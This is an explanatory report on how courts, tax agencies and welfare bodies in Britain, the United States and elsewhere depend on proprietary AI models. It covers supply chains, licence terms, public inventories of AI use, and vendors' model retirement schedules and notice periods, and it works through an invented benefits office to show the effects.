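# Vendor dependence when public authorities run on proprietary AI models

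## What does it mean for a public body to depend on an AI vendor?

Vendor dependence means that an organisation cannot do part of its work without a product that another company controls. Public bodies have depended on vendors for as long as they have bought computers. The stakes are higher when the work is a public authority function, a task that the law gives to a public body and that can bind people, such as judging a case, assessing tax or deciding a benefit claim. Courts, tax agencies and welfare bodies now use large language models to support such tasks, and sometimes to perform parts of them.

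A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. What it learned from an enormous body of writing is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, alter it or stop running it. The vendor of a closed, or proprietary, model keeps the weights, so customers can only send inputs and receive outputs. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, even if the developer hasn't published the training data and code.

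Public bodies have good reasons to buy access to closed models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, describes calling a vendor's model over the internet as the fastest way to get a service running, with almost no hardware to buy. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) accepts that this is fast but objects that the service then depends on models and infrastructure outside national or institutional control.

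### The chain behind one tool

An AI vendor is one company in a long supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation upstream of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work; the receiver is downstream. The paper maps 4,520 organisations from public documents and notes that private deals are missing. A public body is near the downstream end of this network, and citizens are at the very end.

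The British government publishes records of its algorithmic tools, which show some of these chains of dependence. The October 2025 record *GOV.UK Chat*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a chatbot that uses official guidance to answer questions. The chatbot was then in a four-week test with at most 2,000 users. It makes no decisions about people, but its parts are much the same as those of a tool with higher stakes.

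Chips and the cloud (the rented data centres where models run) come at the top. A chip maker cannot switch off a tool that is already running, as a cloud company can, but a chip shortage limits how many such tools can run at once. Amazon Web Services hosts nearly everything in GOV.UK Chat: the language model, the program that steers each exchange, the search index and the database of questions. Amazon also supplies a second model, Titan, which turns text into numbers so that the search can match a question to the right page. Replacing the language model would leave the other parts with Amazon.

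The chatbot runs on Claude Sonnet 4, a language model whose weights belong to the American company Anthropic. The Government Digital Service, which built the chatbot, neither trained nor adjusted the model. The model's identifier includes the date 14 May 2025, which marks it as a pinned version, a fixed release that customers can keep using until the vendor retires it. Anthropic chooses the retirement date, when it will stop serving the version, and the advance notice of this is called deprecation. The Government Digital Service can only prepare for that date, and it reports that it constantly monitors for changes that may affect the chatbot's performance.

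A public body reaches a proprietary model through a gateway run by the vendor or a cloud company. Whoever runs the gateway sets the price, limits the traffic and can close an account. GOV.UK Chat reaches Anthropic's model through Amazon's gateway, Bedrock, so either company could interrupt the service. Vendors also depend on their own suppliers. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 that lets Anthropic suspend customers' access if one of its suppliers cuts it off, without liability for the customers' losses.

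The next components are the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that a tool sends with each question, and the filters that screen inputs and outputs. The authority or its contractor writes the prompt, but only within the vendor's limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates defaults, which developers can change, from hard rules, mostly prohibitions, that neither developers nor users can override. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, lets every customer adjust how strict the content filters are but requires approval to turn them off. Welfare bodies routinely handle claim files that describe domestic violence or self-harm, which a content filter may block. GOV.UK Chat adds its own guardrails, passing each answer through a language model again to check its tone and quality before the user sees it.

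Civil servants built GOV.UK Chat, with advice and engineering support from Anthropic, rather than buying it from an integrator, a company that builds applications on another company's model. In other projects, the integrator does most of the development. According to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a record from the Department for Work and Pensions, a team of mainly Accenture staff developed a tool that sorts incoming letters, under the department's project managers.

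An integrator can also change which models its product runs on. IBM, according to data from Cen and colleagues, rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one. In January 2026 Microsoft switched on Anthropic's models by default in its Copilot assistant for most commercial customers. It left them off by default in the EU, the EFTA states and the UK, and did not offer them in its government clouds. Administrators could switch the models off but lost some features if they did. Microsoft accurately presented the change as a wider choice of models, but it also added another company to the supply chain of customers who had the models on by default and did nothing.

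A public authority has more control over its own data than over any other part of the AI supply chain. GOV.UK Chat searches roughly 100,000 pages of guidance, and the number changes daily, so its answers can change because the guidance did, without any action by a vendor. Some tools have an official who can reject an output, but only based on what the screen shows. Citizens cannot change or stop any part of the chain, but they can complain, ask for reasons or appeal, normally to the authority rather than to the companies that supply it.

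Few of these parties know what the others know. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists reasons why users of such a system may be unaware of risks that the law expects them to manage. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons, and sometimes create risks without noticing. Other risks come from how the parts interact, so they appear only once the system is in use.

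### How a licence differs from a purchase

Older benefits software makes a useful comparison. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) cites the eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California as hand-coded systems, in which programmers write the decision rules. Those platforms failed people, typically because somebody had coded a rule wrongly or distorted the policy while coding it. But someone with access to the program can find and correct the faulty line, and an agency that runs its own copy knows that the correction will stay in place.

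A customer of a closed model gets access to it, not a copy. OpenAI's standard services agreement, in its May 2025 version, grants a non-exclusive right to access and use its services, but no ownership. OpenAI may update the services. If an update materially reduces what they can do, OpenAI notifies the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract on thirty days' notice. The agreement gives the customer no right to keep the earlier version. OpenAI may suspend access when the law requires it, when the customer breaks its policies or when it needs to deal with a security emergency, in some cases without warning. The customer may not reverse engineer the services. These are the standard terms, and a large government can negotiate better ones.

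Public bodies are already used to remote hosting and unrequested updates, since a lot of ordinary office software now comes by subscription. The harder problem with a proprietary AI model is that the buyer cannot see how it works. This is partly because the vendor keeps it secret, but Rystrøm and colleagues also place language models among systems whose learned logic is hard even for experts to inspect meaningfully. An agency that obtained the weights would still find no line containing the rule for refusing a claim.

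That leaves testing, which means running cases through the model and looking at the outputs. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a polemic in favour of open-weight models, holds that a government cannot verify what it cannot inspect. This seems too strong as a general statement, since an agency can learn a good deal from running a few thousand of its own old cases through a model. The paper is more convincing about the vendor's power to modify or withdraw the service, which the vendor keeps whatever its current usage policy (its rules on what the model may be used for) allows. A test result holds only for the version tested, so after a change the agency has to test again on its own cases, which is called revalidation.

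Buyers can narrow the gap somewhat. Lu and colleagues describe a dedicated instance, a deployment reserved for one customer, as a steadier environment where the version does not change unexpectedly. They say a government can sometimes keep such an instance inside a cloud it has approved. Even then, the vendor keeps the weights of a closed model.

### Drafting, recommending, deciding

How much vendor dependence matters varies with what the tool does for the official. When the tool drafts, the model summarises a file or writes a letter, and the official works out the result. When it recommends, the model proposes a result or ranks cases, and the official accepts or rejects its output. When it decides, the output takes effect before anyone has looked at the case. Rystrøm and colleagues note that earlier research similarly divides AI by whether it suggests, offloads or supersedes human judgement.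 They add that the division gives little information about the technology, because a tool that "suggests" may produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of prose.

The borders between these uses are not firm. A tool that drafts a refusal letter is also partly recommending refusal. The letter-sorting tool at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reads about 25,000 documents a day and flags people who may be at risk, for example of suicide or domestic violence. DWP states that the tool neither makes nor influences decisions on entitlement, and the design supports this, since staff handle every claim as they did before. But the tool does recommend whom to contact urgently.

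Governments and legislators have also had to define when a tool influences a decision. UK government policy on which tools need a public record cites a score that helps a department determine who is eligible for benefits as an example of a tool that influences decisions about people. The EU's AI Act exempts some systems from its high-risk class, including those that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare an assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) explain how to interpret this exemption. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission wants it read narrowly, and it no longer applies when a tool is part of a larger system whose joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. On that view, a summariser that is exempt on its own loses the exemption once its summaries feed a system that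 recommends decisions and materially influences them.

How much to use AI for a given task is partly an empirical question. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested language models on case notes at a large Canadian child-welfare agency. The models could help show whether a family was progressing towards the goals in its plan and where casework had gaps. But they missed developments that took a social worker's trained discretion to recognise, which was where staff most wanted help. The language model was Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024 that the team ran locally because the notes were sensitive. Stronger models may well do better, so the result is a better guide to which parts of the work are hard than to what AI can do today.

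### Four kinds of dependence

Technical dependence means that the service stops or changes when a component does. One practical test is to ask what would be left if the model disappeared overnight. Users of GOV.UK Chat would go back to the search box. An agency that had reorganised its staff around a tool would struggle to do its work unless it had a fallback, a prepared way to continue with another model or with people. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* adds that moving to another vendor gets harder once one is established, particularly when it has added proprietary features. In the extreme case, called lock-in, changing vendors costs so much that the customer stays with a worse or more expensive offer.

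Contractual dependence arises because the terms set what the authority may do with the model and when its access can end. They can also leave duties with the authority. Under one reseller's terms for offering Anthropic's models to US government customers, the customer must judge whether outputs suit its purpose and where a human should review them, although it cannot see inside the model.

Jurisdictional dependence arises because a vendor answers to the courts and government of its own country, even when its customer is a public body in another. For example, OpenAI has the right to suspend a customer when the law requires it. Small buyers are worse off. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes how a state in the Global South that makes up a small share of a vendor's market may find nobody who has to answer its questions. The model's documentation is in one jurisdiction, its training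 in another and the affected children in a third, so everyone involved can truthfully say that responsibility also lies elsewhere.

An authority can avoid one kind of dependence but still have another. The Guardian's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears about reliance* (2025) reported that Humphrey, a set of AI tools for British civil servants, uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The government paid for them on a pay-as-you-go basis through existing cloud contracts and could swap models as better ones appeared. This avoids contractual dependence on any one model vendor, but all three companies are under American jurisdiction, and the cloud contracts stay in place when the models change.

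Loss of in-house knowledge is the slowest of the four and probably the hardest to notice. Rystrøm and colleagues think agencies are tempted to rely on a vendor's general benchmarks instead of testing a model on the local task. Their example is MyCity, a New York City chatbot for business owners that wrongly told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The Government Digital Service instead wrote its own test questions with ideal answers, which it can reuse on any successor model. Agencies can also lose knowledge of the work itself. Officials who only approve drafts may get worse at deciding claims unaided, though how quickly that would happen in a benefits office is a guess.

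### An invented benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office receives 40,000 claims a month. All the figures here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A month has 20 working days, so 2,000 claims arrive each day. The office's 100 officials each spend five hours a day on claims.

An integrator has sold the office a tool built on a closed model. A foreign vendor runs a pinned version of that model in a commercial cloud. For each claim, the tool summarises the evidence, recommends an award or a refusal, and drafts the statement of reasons, the account of facts, rules and reasoning that an authority owes to the person its decision affects. An official reads the result and signs. The office has a contract with the integrator but none with the vendor.

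The tool cuts the time for a claim from 30 minutes to 15, which lets the 100 officials just keep pace with 2,000 claims a day. Without it they would finish 1,000 a day, and the office would need 100 more people to do the same work by hand. The office bought the tool for that saving, but it would be 100 people short if it lost the tool, and after a week 5,000 people would be waiting.

A change in the model can be harder to spot than an outage. Suppose the vendor retires the pinned version and the replacement recommends refusal in one more claim out of every hundred. Each month 400 people would get a different recommendation, and an official could not detect the change from a single file.

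## How much do courts, tax agencies and welfare bodies rely on commercial models?

Public bodies in Britain and the United States already use commercial AI widely for drafting, searching and sorting. In the best-documented cases, an official still decides the claim, audit or appeal. It is hard to estimate how much of the work would stop if the vendors withdrew, because governments that keep lists of AI tools seldom record which model each tool runs on.

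### Courts

Judges in England and Wales have Copilot Chat, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant, on their official devices. The judiciary's October 2025 guidance lists summarising as a potentially useful task for such tools but advises against using them for legal research. In a 2025 decision, the tax tribunal judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used Copilot Chat as a drafting aid, to summarise the papers in a procedural dispute with HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority. He decided the case without a hearing, and said that he had checked the summaries and that the judgement was his own. Few judges have described their use of AI so openly.

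The Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for court administration in England and Wales, signed a memorandum with OpenAI to give civil servants ChatGPT Enterprise, as Computer Weekly's *Ministry of Justice's OpenAI deal paves way to sovereign AI* reported. The memorandum includes an option to keep customers' data in the UK, but the model's weights stay with OpenAI. Much of the wider justice system seems to be at an early stage. At a roundtable described in Civil Service World's *Realising the opportunities of AI in justice, policing and security* (2026), senior officials were still discussing how to get beyond isolated pilots.

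Singapore's courts worked with an integrator, the American company Harvey, which built its legal assistant on OpenAI's models. They worked on tools that translate and summarise documents for people who represent themselves in the small claims tribunals. The tools also draft text for litigants rather than judges to read. Many Chinese public bodies, by contrast, run downloadable models on machines they control.

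### Tax agencies

The Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022. About 80% of them involved some degree of contracting, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. That share covers contracting of every kind, so reliance on closed language models must be lower. Two of the uses date from 2008, long before such models existed, and a contractor may build a system that the agency can keep.

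Agentforce, made by Salesforce, is the clearest case of a commercial product near legal work. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) reported that the IRS would use it in the Office of Chief Counsel, the Taxpayer Advocate Service and the Office of Appeals, for tasks such as search and case summaries. The Office of Appeals hears taxpayers who dispute an IRS finding and want to settle out of court, so a summary that left out a taxpayer's best point could do real harm. Salesforce is an integrator whose customers can run Agentforce on models from several companies, so readers can't tell from the product's name which company's model wrote a given summary.

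Most of the IRS's tools against fraud and non-compliance search tax returns or fraud reports for the riskiest cases and produce a score or suggestion. An IRS official then decides whether to open an audit or investigation. GAO counted 43 uses of this kind, 18 of them in operation. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* describes one deployed tool that compares the outputs of several machine-learning models to flag possible fraud for a person to review.

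The IRS will probably rely more on vendors. The Treasury, its parent department, now requires written justification from officials who want to buy a noncommercial solution. Its chief information officer told GAO that preapproved commercial tools would cost less than custom models, and IRS officials agreed that some of these tools can make sense with the right controls. But the IRS has fewer people to run those controls. Its research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, and its procurement office lost over 40% of its staff in about a month.

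FedScoop reports that vendor problems also forced the IRS to have its own staff process most paper returns manually, which put its goal of mostly paperless processing out of reach for 2026. The agency still had people who could do the work, though the episode concerned scanning and digitisation contracts more than language models.

Less is public about HMRC, and Tax Adviser's *AI in tax administration* states that no public list shows where the authority uses AI. Based on discussions with HMRC, the article identifies two main areas: risk checks when people file returns or claim repayments, and VAT fraud detection. HMRC was also developing an internal language model for its officers. It is unclear from the description whether this was HMRC's own model or a private gateway to someone else's, which makes a large difference to vendor dependence.

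In December 2023 Thomas Elsbury, whose business handles claims for research and development tax relief, asked HMRC whether the team that checks such claims used models like ChatGPT. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025) recounts that HMRC first confirmed it held relevant information but withheld it, on the ground that disclosure would prejudice the assessment or collection of tax. HMRC later refused to confirm or deny that it held any, and the Information Commissioner accepted this. The First-tier Tribunal disagreed and ordered HMRC to hand over information, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI freedom of information ruling sends warning to HMRC*. By then the request was more than a year and a half old.

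### Welfare bodies

The American Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, reported about 33 AI uses for 2025. Seventeen of them support service delivery and benefits processing, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a hospital system as well as a benefits system, reported 367 uses. Oliverio's *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare, benefits and services* (2026) describes a range from clinical tools to software that helps process benefits. The uses that the VA rates as high-impact include a voice bot for its call centres.

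Britain's DWP uses both bought and in-house tools. The letter scanner that Accenture staff helped to build runs on Amazon's cloud, and officials see only its labels and a daily report of the people it flags. DWP's *Conversational Platform* describes a telephone assistant that asks callers why they are ringing, uses speech recognition to interpret their replies, and either directs them to a website or passes them to an adviser.

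A third tool flags messages from Universal Credit claimants that may indicate a risk of harm, so that staff can answer them sooner. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* records no external supplier. The department managed this without a contractor, although the task resembles the letter scanner's.

Commercial models are also moving closer to direct contact with benefit claimants. Anthropic has described an assistant for GOV.UK, powered by its Claude model, that will first help people find work and training and learn what support is available. It is meant to guide users through government processes, which goes further than answering questions as GOV.UK Chat does. An assistant of this kind wouldn't award or refuse benefits, but it could affect whether people apply for them.

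### What the British government discloses

The most direct evidence of which models government AI tools run on comes from the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government. On 5 November 2026 Computer Weekly reported that the department, answering a freedom-of-information request, had said ten of its eleven AI tools rely on models from US companies. The department withheld its plans for handling an outage.

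Ten out of eleven is a very high share, and it fits Humphrey's reliance on three American firms. But it counts every tool equally, whether a few dozen people are trying it out or a whole department uses it every day. Most of the tools are also aids for officials at the centre of government. Cabinet Office's *Assist*, for example, describes a tool that government communicators use to brainstorm, draft and review their work. If it failed, press officers would write more slowly, but claimants would still be paid. The withheld outage plans are a bigger gap in the evidence, because without them an outsider cannot tell whether a fallback exists. There may be a sound security reason for withholding them.

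Governments can also give up their own tools as they adopt commercial ones. Redbox, a UK government-built assistant, gave officials secure access to large language models and had more than 6,000 users. The government's list of tools now marks it as retired and, in that context, mentions enterprise products like Copilot. Redbox already relied on models that others had trained, and its retirement moved the application to a vendor too.

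A minister has said that Britain has no central record of models. It does have a public register of algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and the register held 157 records by 23 November 2026. The form for these records includes a question about whether an external supplier was involved. A complete record can be informative, as DSIT's record for GOV.UK Chat is.

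The register covers much less than the whole public sector. The government made publishing in it mandatory for central departments in February 2024 and said it intended to extend the duty later. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages other public bodies to publish. Local councils, which still decide many claims for housing benefit and council tax support, can therefore choose not to. The duty also applies only to certain tools, broadly those that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect the public. It may not cover a general-purpose assistant on an official's desktop, even if the official uses it on case files all day.

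The UK government makes publication the default but also lets departments leave out information that is too sensitive or confidential to put online. Some exemption is reasonable, since a full description of a fraud model could help fraudsters evade it. But a missing entry in the register doesn't show whether a department has no tool, has an exempt one or hasn't completed the paperwork.

Transparency records can take a while to appear. In September 2025 the Information Commissioner's decision *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2025) dealt with a request for information about the AI tools that DWP intended to list on the transparency register. DWP had refused the request under an exemption for information that an authority already plans to publish. The commissioner ruled that DWP was not entitled to rely on that exemption.

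### The American inventory

The United States has a far longer list, with 3,611 AI uses from 56 agencies in the 2025 federal inventory, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings counts 41 agencies, presumably because some of the 56 had nothing to list individually. Of the 3,611 uses, 1,818 have reached deployment or a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

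Government Executive puts the 2025 growth in disclosed US government AI use at 105%, while Brookings and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put it at almost 70%. They differ because the higher figure starts from 1,757 uses in 2024, whereas Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130. Even the lower figure overstates the change in practice. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, about a quarter of the total increase, because it had started to report research projects. NASA told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much.

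Most entries don't record who developed the tool. Among the roughly 1,600 that do, Brookings found that contractors had a part in 72% of the deployed projects, while in-house work and contracting were about even among projects not yet deployed. Brookings suggests that newer projects may rely more on in-house skill, or that agencies may be able to build a prototype but need a vendor to run it at scale. The second explanation would be more worrying for vendor dependence, but the data are not enough to tell which is right.

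Few entries in the list name a commercial model. Government Executive found Microsoft's Copilot in 102 entries and Anthropic's Claude in 25, before the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software. Together they appear in at most 127 entries, or 3.5% of the total. But a White House budget official said at a FedScoop event that more than three quarters of the major agencies had given a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini to at least 10,000 employees.

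The US federal inventory of AI uses is weakest where dependence on commercial models is probably greatest. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report 20 common uses in bulk unless a particular use is high-impact. These include writing first drafts, summarising long reports, sorting incoming email and searching agency information, the tasks for which officials most often use a commercial language model. When agencies do report a use individually, the form has a field for the vendor's name but none for the underlying model or its version, so an agency can name an integrator without identifying the company whose model it uses.

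The inventory also mixes very different technologies. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an earlier audit of eleven agencies, generative AI made up 282 of the 1,110 uses reported for 2024. Such uses had grown about ninefold in a year, so their share is surely higher now. The other uses include image recognition, forecasting and risk scores, some of which an agency could run for years without a vendor's permission.

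### Assistance or decision?

Staff assistance is by far the more common form in these records. The tools with the clearest documentation sort as follows.

| Body | Tool | Who supplies it | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, England and Wales | Copilot Chat | Microsoft | Drafts summaries |
| Small claims tribunals, Singapore | Translation and summaries | Harvey | Drafts for litigants |
| IRS, United States | Agentforce | Salesforce | Drafts summaries, searches |
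| IRS, United States | Audit and fraud scores | In-house teams and contractors | Recommends cases to examine |
| DWP, Britain | Letter scanner | Mainly Accenture staff | Recommends whom to contact |
| DWP, Britain | Urgent Journal Messages | No external supplier | Recommends which messages to read first |

In *Social Security Benefits* (2025), a parliamentary answer given in July, a minister at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) stated that the department does not use AI to replace human judgement in determining or denying a payment. Under that policy, a model's score could still decide which claims are examined more closely, even if a person signs every refusal. The barristers' magazine *Counsel* cites DWP's own fairness analyses of a model that refers claims for benefit advances, which found significant disparities by age, reported illness, nationality and couple status even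 with officials involved in the process.

Some automated tools handle peripheral tasks without staff. The IRS had 11 voice bots and two chatbots for taxpayers in June 2025, and GAO reports nearly 25 million sessions with them in that year's filing season, up from just over 5 million the year before. DWP's telephone assistant routes callers by itself. These tools do not decide what anyone owes or receives, although a taxpayer who gets a wrong answer may file a wrong return.

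Fully automated decisions with legal force are not new, but they usually come from hand-coded rules. Since 2017, for example, Germany's tax code has allowed tax offices to issue assessments entirely by machine when there is no reason for an official to handle the case. An office that owns such a program doesn't depend on a vendor in the way that an office running a proprietary AI model does.

The number of AI uses that the American government counts as risky depends on its definition. Under President Biden, agencies had to flag AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome that mattered to people's rights or safety. The Trump administration's "high-impact" label applies when the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision. An AI summary that an official reads before refusing a claim might well count under the Biden definition but not under the Trump one. Sorelle Friedler,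 a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, told FedScoop that whether AI is part of the decision-making process would be a much easier line to draw.

Brookings could match about 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those flagged under Biden, 85% kept a high-impact label under the new test and 32 lost it, more than half of them because the agency said that AI was not the principal basis for a decision. In all, 445 uses carry the label, almost half of them at the VA. The more serious problem is that over 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lack some of the required information about how the agency manages the risks.

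### Why nobody has a full count

Some of the gaps are deliberate. The American inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and it omits the federal courts because it covers only the executive branch. The IRS could withhold 65 of its 126 AI uses from the public as sensitive or as research, so the published list covered less than half. That list was also unavailable for a time in 2025, when FedScoop's *Lack of IRS transparency on AI jeopardizes public trust, advisory panel says* reported that it had disappeared.

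Other gaps exist because agencies don't always know where they are using AI. IRS officials responsible for a contract with ID.me, which verifies taxpayers' identities, told GAO they had been unaware that the company used AI. Criminal investigators at the IRS had several contracted AI tools that were missing from the agency's internal list. Procurement officials had not checked thousands of contract documents for AI, and a search for the word might miss some uses, since contracts tend to specify the result and leave the technology to the supplier. The IRS has since tightened its policy, as GAO acknowledged. Even a diligent agency would struggle to notice when a supplier adds a language model to a product the agency bought years earlier. A register would also miss officials who paste case files into personal chatbot accounts.

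Invoices give a firmer picture, but of cloud spending rather than model use. The Next Web (2026) cites an analysis in which 95% of British central and local public bodies spent money on the largest cloud companies in 2023/24. Including software that runs on those companies' platforms, the share was 99% of more than 1,100 organisations. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell language models through the same cloud accounts, so an authority that wants to try one may not need a new supplier, and its use may appear in spending records as a slightly larger cloud bill.

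## What happens when a vendor changes or retires the model?

On 15 June 2026, Anthropic stopped serving the version of Claude Sonnet 4 that GOV.UK Chat had used in its 2025 test, according to Anthropic's list of retirements, *Model deprecations*. That date did not apply to the chatbot because it reaches the model through Amazon Web Services (AWS), and some cloud companies set their own dates. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives 14 October 2026 as the end date in 23 AWS regions. After that date, any service still calling the version in those regions would have got an error in reply to every question.

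### From notice to shutdown

An application calls a model by a name that is either floating or pinned. A floating name points to whichever release the vendor currently assigns to it, while a pinned name stays with one release. Google offers floating names for its Gemini models and switches them automatically when a new stable version comes out, so an agency's tool could start behaving differently without anyone at the agency changing it. Pinning guards against this, but the vendor can still retire the model. When Anthropic retires Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2027, the model's dated and undated names will both stop working.

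Vendors usually retire a model in steps. The vendor releases a newer model and may mark the old one as legacy to warn customers to plan a move. It then sets a retirement date and recommends a replacement. It may also shut out new customers, as Microsoft does 12 months after a model's launch. Existing customers can keep using the old model while they test the new one, but requests to the old model start to fail on the retirement date.

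Some Microsoft customers avoid that failure because the company moves them to the replacement model. On standard deployments, customers can choose to upgrade whenever Microsoft sets a new default version, to upgrade only at retirement, or never to upgrade, in which case the service stops at retirement. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft moved customers using two versions of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. In its separate cloud for American government bodies, it moved users of one of those versions to GPT-4.1 instead. Two agencies that used the same model in March could therefore be using different models in April.

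A public authority with a fallback could reasonably prefer the setting that stops the service to one that upgrades the model automatically. The hypothetical benefits office would fall behind during an outage, but it would know about the problem the same morning. An automatic upgrade could change its recommendations without anyone noticing.

### Notice periods and lifetimes

Vendors mostly promise two to six months' notice, and recent models have mostly lasted 12 to 18 months. Amazon has one set of rules for models launched before 7 September 2026 and another, set out in AWS's *Model lifecycle*, for those launched since.

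| Where the customer gets the model | Notice | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, directly | At least 60 days | Opus 4.1 lasted 12 months, Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 |
| OpenAI, directly | At least 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months |
| Microsoft, commercial cloud | Date set at launch; reminder at least 60 days before | 18 months |
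| Microsoft, American government cloud | Same reminder; replacement there to test about 30 days before | Normally until 18 months after the commercial launch |
| AWS | 6 months; 45 days for some newer models | At least 12 months for models launched before September 2026 |
| Google | Date announced once the next stable version is out | Gemini 2.0 Flash lasted 16 months |

The stated minimum notice periods have exceptions. OpenAI may move faster for safety or compliance reasons. It also gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1, announcing on 14 October 2026 that it would shut the model down on 14 January 2027, and its list doesn't explain the shorter period. Vendors can also postpone retirements. On 14 September 2026 Google moved the retirement of one Gemini image model from October to the following March, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The delay helped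 customers still using the model, but not those who had already rushed to leave it. Microsoft does not grant extensions on request.

Agencies have less time to switch models in government clouds. Microsoft typically offers only one version of a model at a time there, with a 30-day overlap when a new one arrives. The replacement appears in the commercial cloud about 90 days before the old version is retired, so an agency could start testing there, but only with cases it may lawfully put in a commercial cloud, which would often exclude real claim files.

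Microsoft has sometimes given government customers more time than its rule requires. It scheduled GPT-4.1 to retire in October 2026 for commercial customers and in October 2027 for government customers. GPT-4.1 was the government replacement for a GPT-4o version due to retire on 1 October 2026, so under the commercial date agencies would have had to switch models twice in two weeks.

Customers who buy a model through a reseller may get less notice than the developer gives. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells other firms' models, gives 14 days as standard, although it may adjust this for models from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

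All of these periods are short for public administration. Microsoft typically gives at least 12 months' notice before it retires an ordinary cloud feature. An American federal service contract often runs for five years, counting its options, about four times as long as Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted. HMRC can normally assess tax up to four years after the end of the tax year, and up to 20 years if the taxpayer deliberately paid too little. The dispute over Thomas Elsbury's request for information about HMRC's use of AI lasted longer than Claude Opus 4.1 did.

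### What customers do with the notice

Many developers replace a retired model only after it has been shut down. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for changes that moved an application off a model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had announced it would retire. Kim matched 5,139 changes to an official announcement. Of the 3,933 that concerned models since shut down, an estimated 82% came after the shutdown, and the median change came 39 days after it.

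Developers were more likely to move before shutdown when they had longer notice. With 60 to 114 days' notice, they made 89% of the moves away from Anthropic's models after shutdown. With a year's notice, they made 13% of the moves away from OpenAI's Assistants API after shutdown. Kim points out that the comparison is not quite fair. Leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may have made people plan, whereas leaving a model can mean changing one name.

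A late change doesn't always mean the service broke. Of the genuine late moves that two coders checked by hand, 40% were repairs, while 45% looked like planned work with no mention of a failure. Silent failures, in which the program caught the error and carried on, made up about 8% of genuine moves and are more worrying for a public body. One dog-breed identifier answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A benefits tool that failed this way might show officials an empty summary or the same recommendation for everyone.

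An agency with a service manager and a support contract would probably do better than these projects, most of which are not public services. But popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones, and one of Kim's explanations applies well to government. Vendors email the account that created the access key, and that account may belong to a contractor. At the invented benefits office, the warning would go to the integrator. Anthropic also tells customers who use its models through a cloud platform to check retirement dates themselves rather than rely on an email.

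### Same accuracy, different answers

If the office moves in time, and both the old and new models correctly recommend award or refusal on 95% of claims, the vendor could truthfully report no change in accuracy.

Two models disagree on a yes-or-no question when exactly one of them is wrong. Each of these models is wrong on 5% of claims, so they disagree on 10% of claims if their errors never overlap and on none if their errors are identical. In general, the disagreement rate is 10% minus twice the share of claims that both get wrong.

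Ten per cent of 40,000 claims is 4,000 people a month. Half of them now get the wrong recommendation when the old model would have given the right one, and for the other 2,000 the reverse is true. The average doesn't change because the two groups cancel out.

The 10% is a maximum, and the real figure is probably lower because models tend to get the same difficult cases wrong. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of scores that predict reoffending, concludes that disagreement between equally good models may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests. If the office's two models were both wrong on the same 2.5% of claims, they would disagree on 5%, or 2,000 people a month.

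### What researchers have measured

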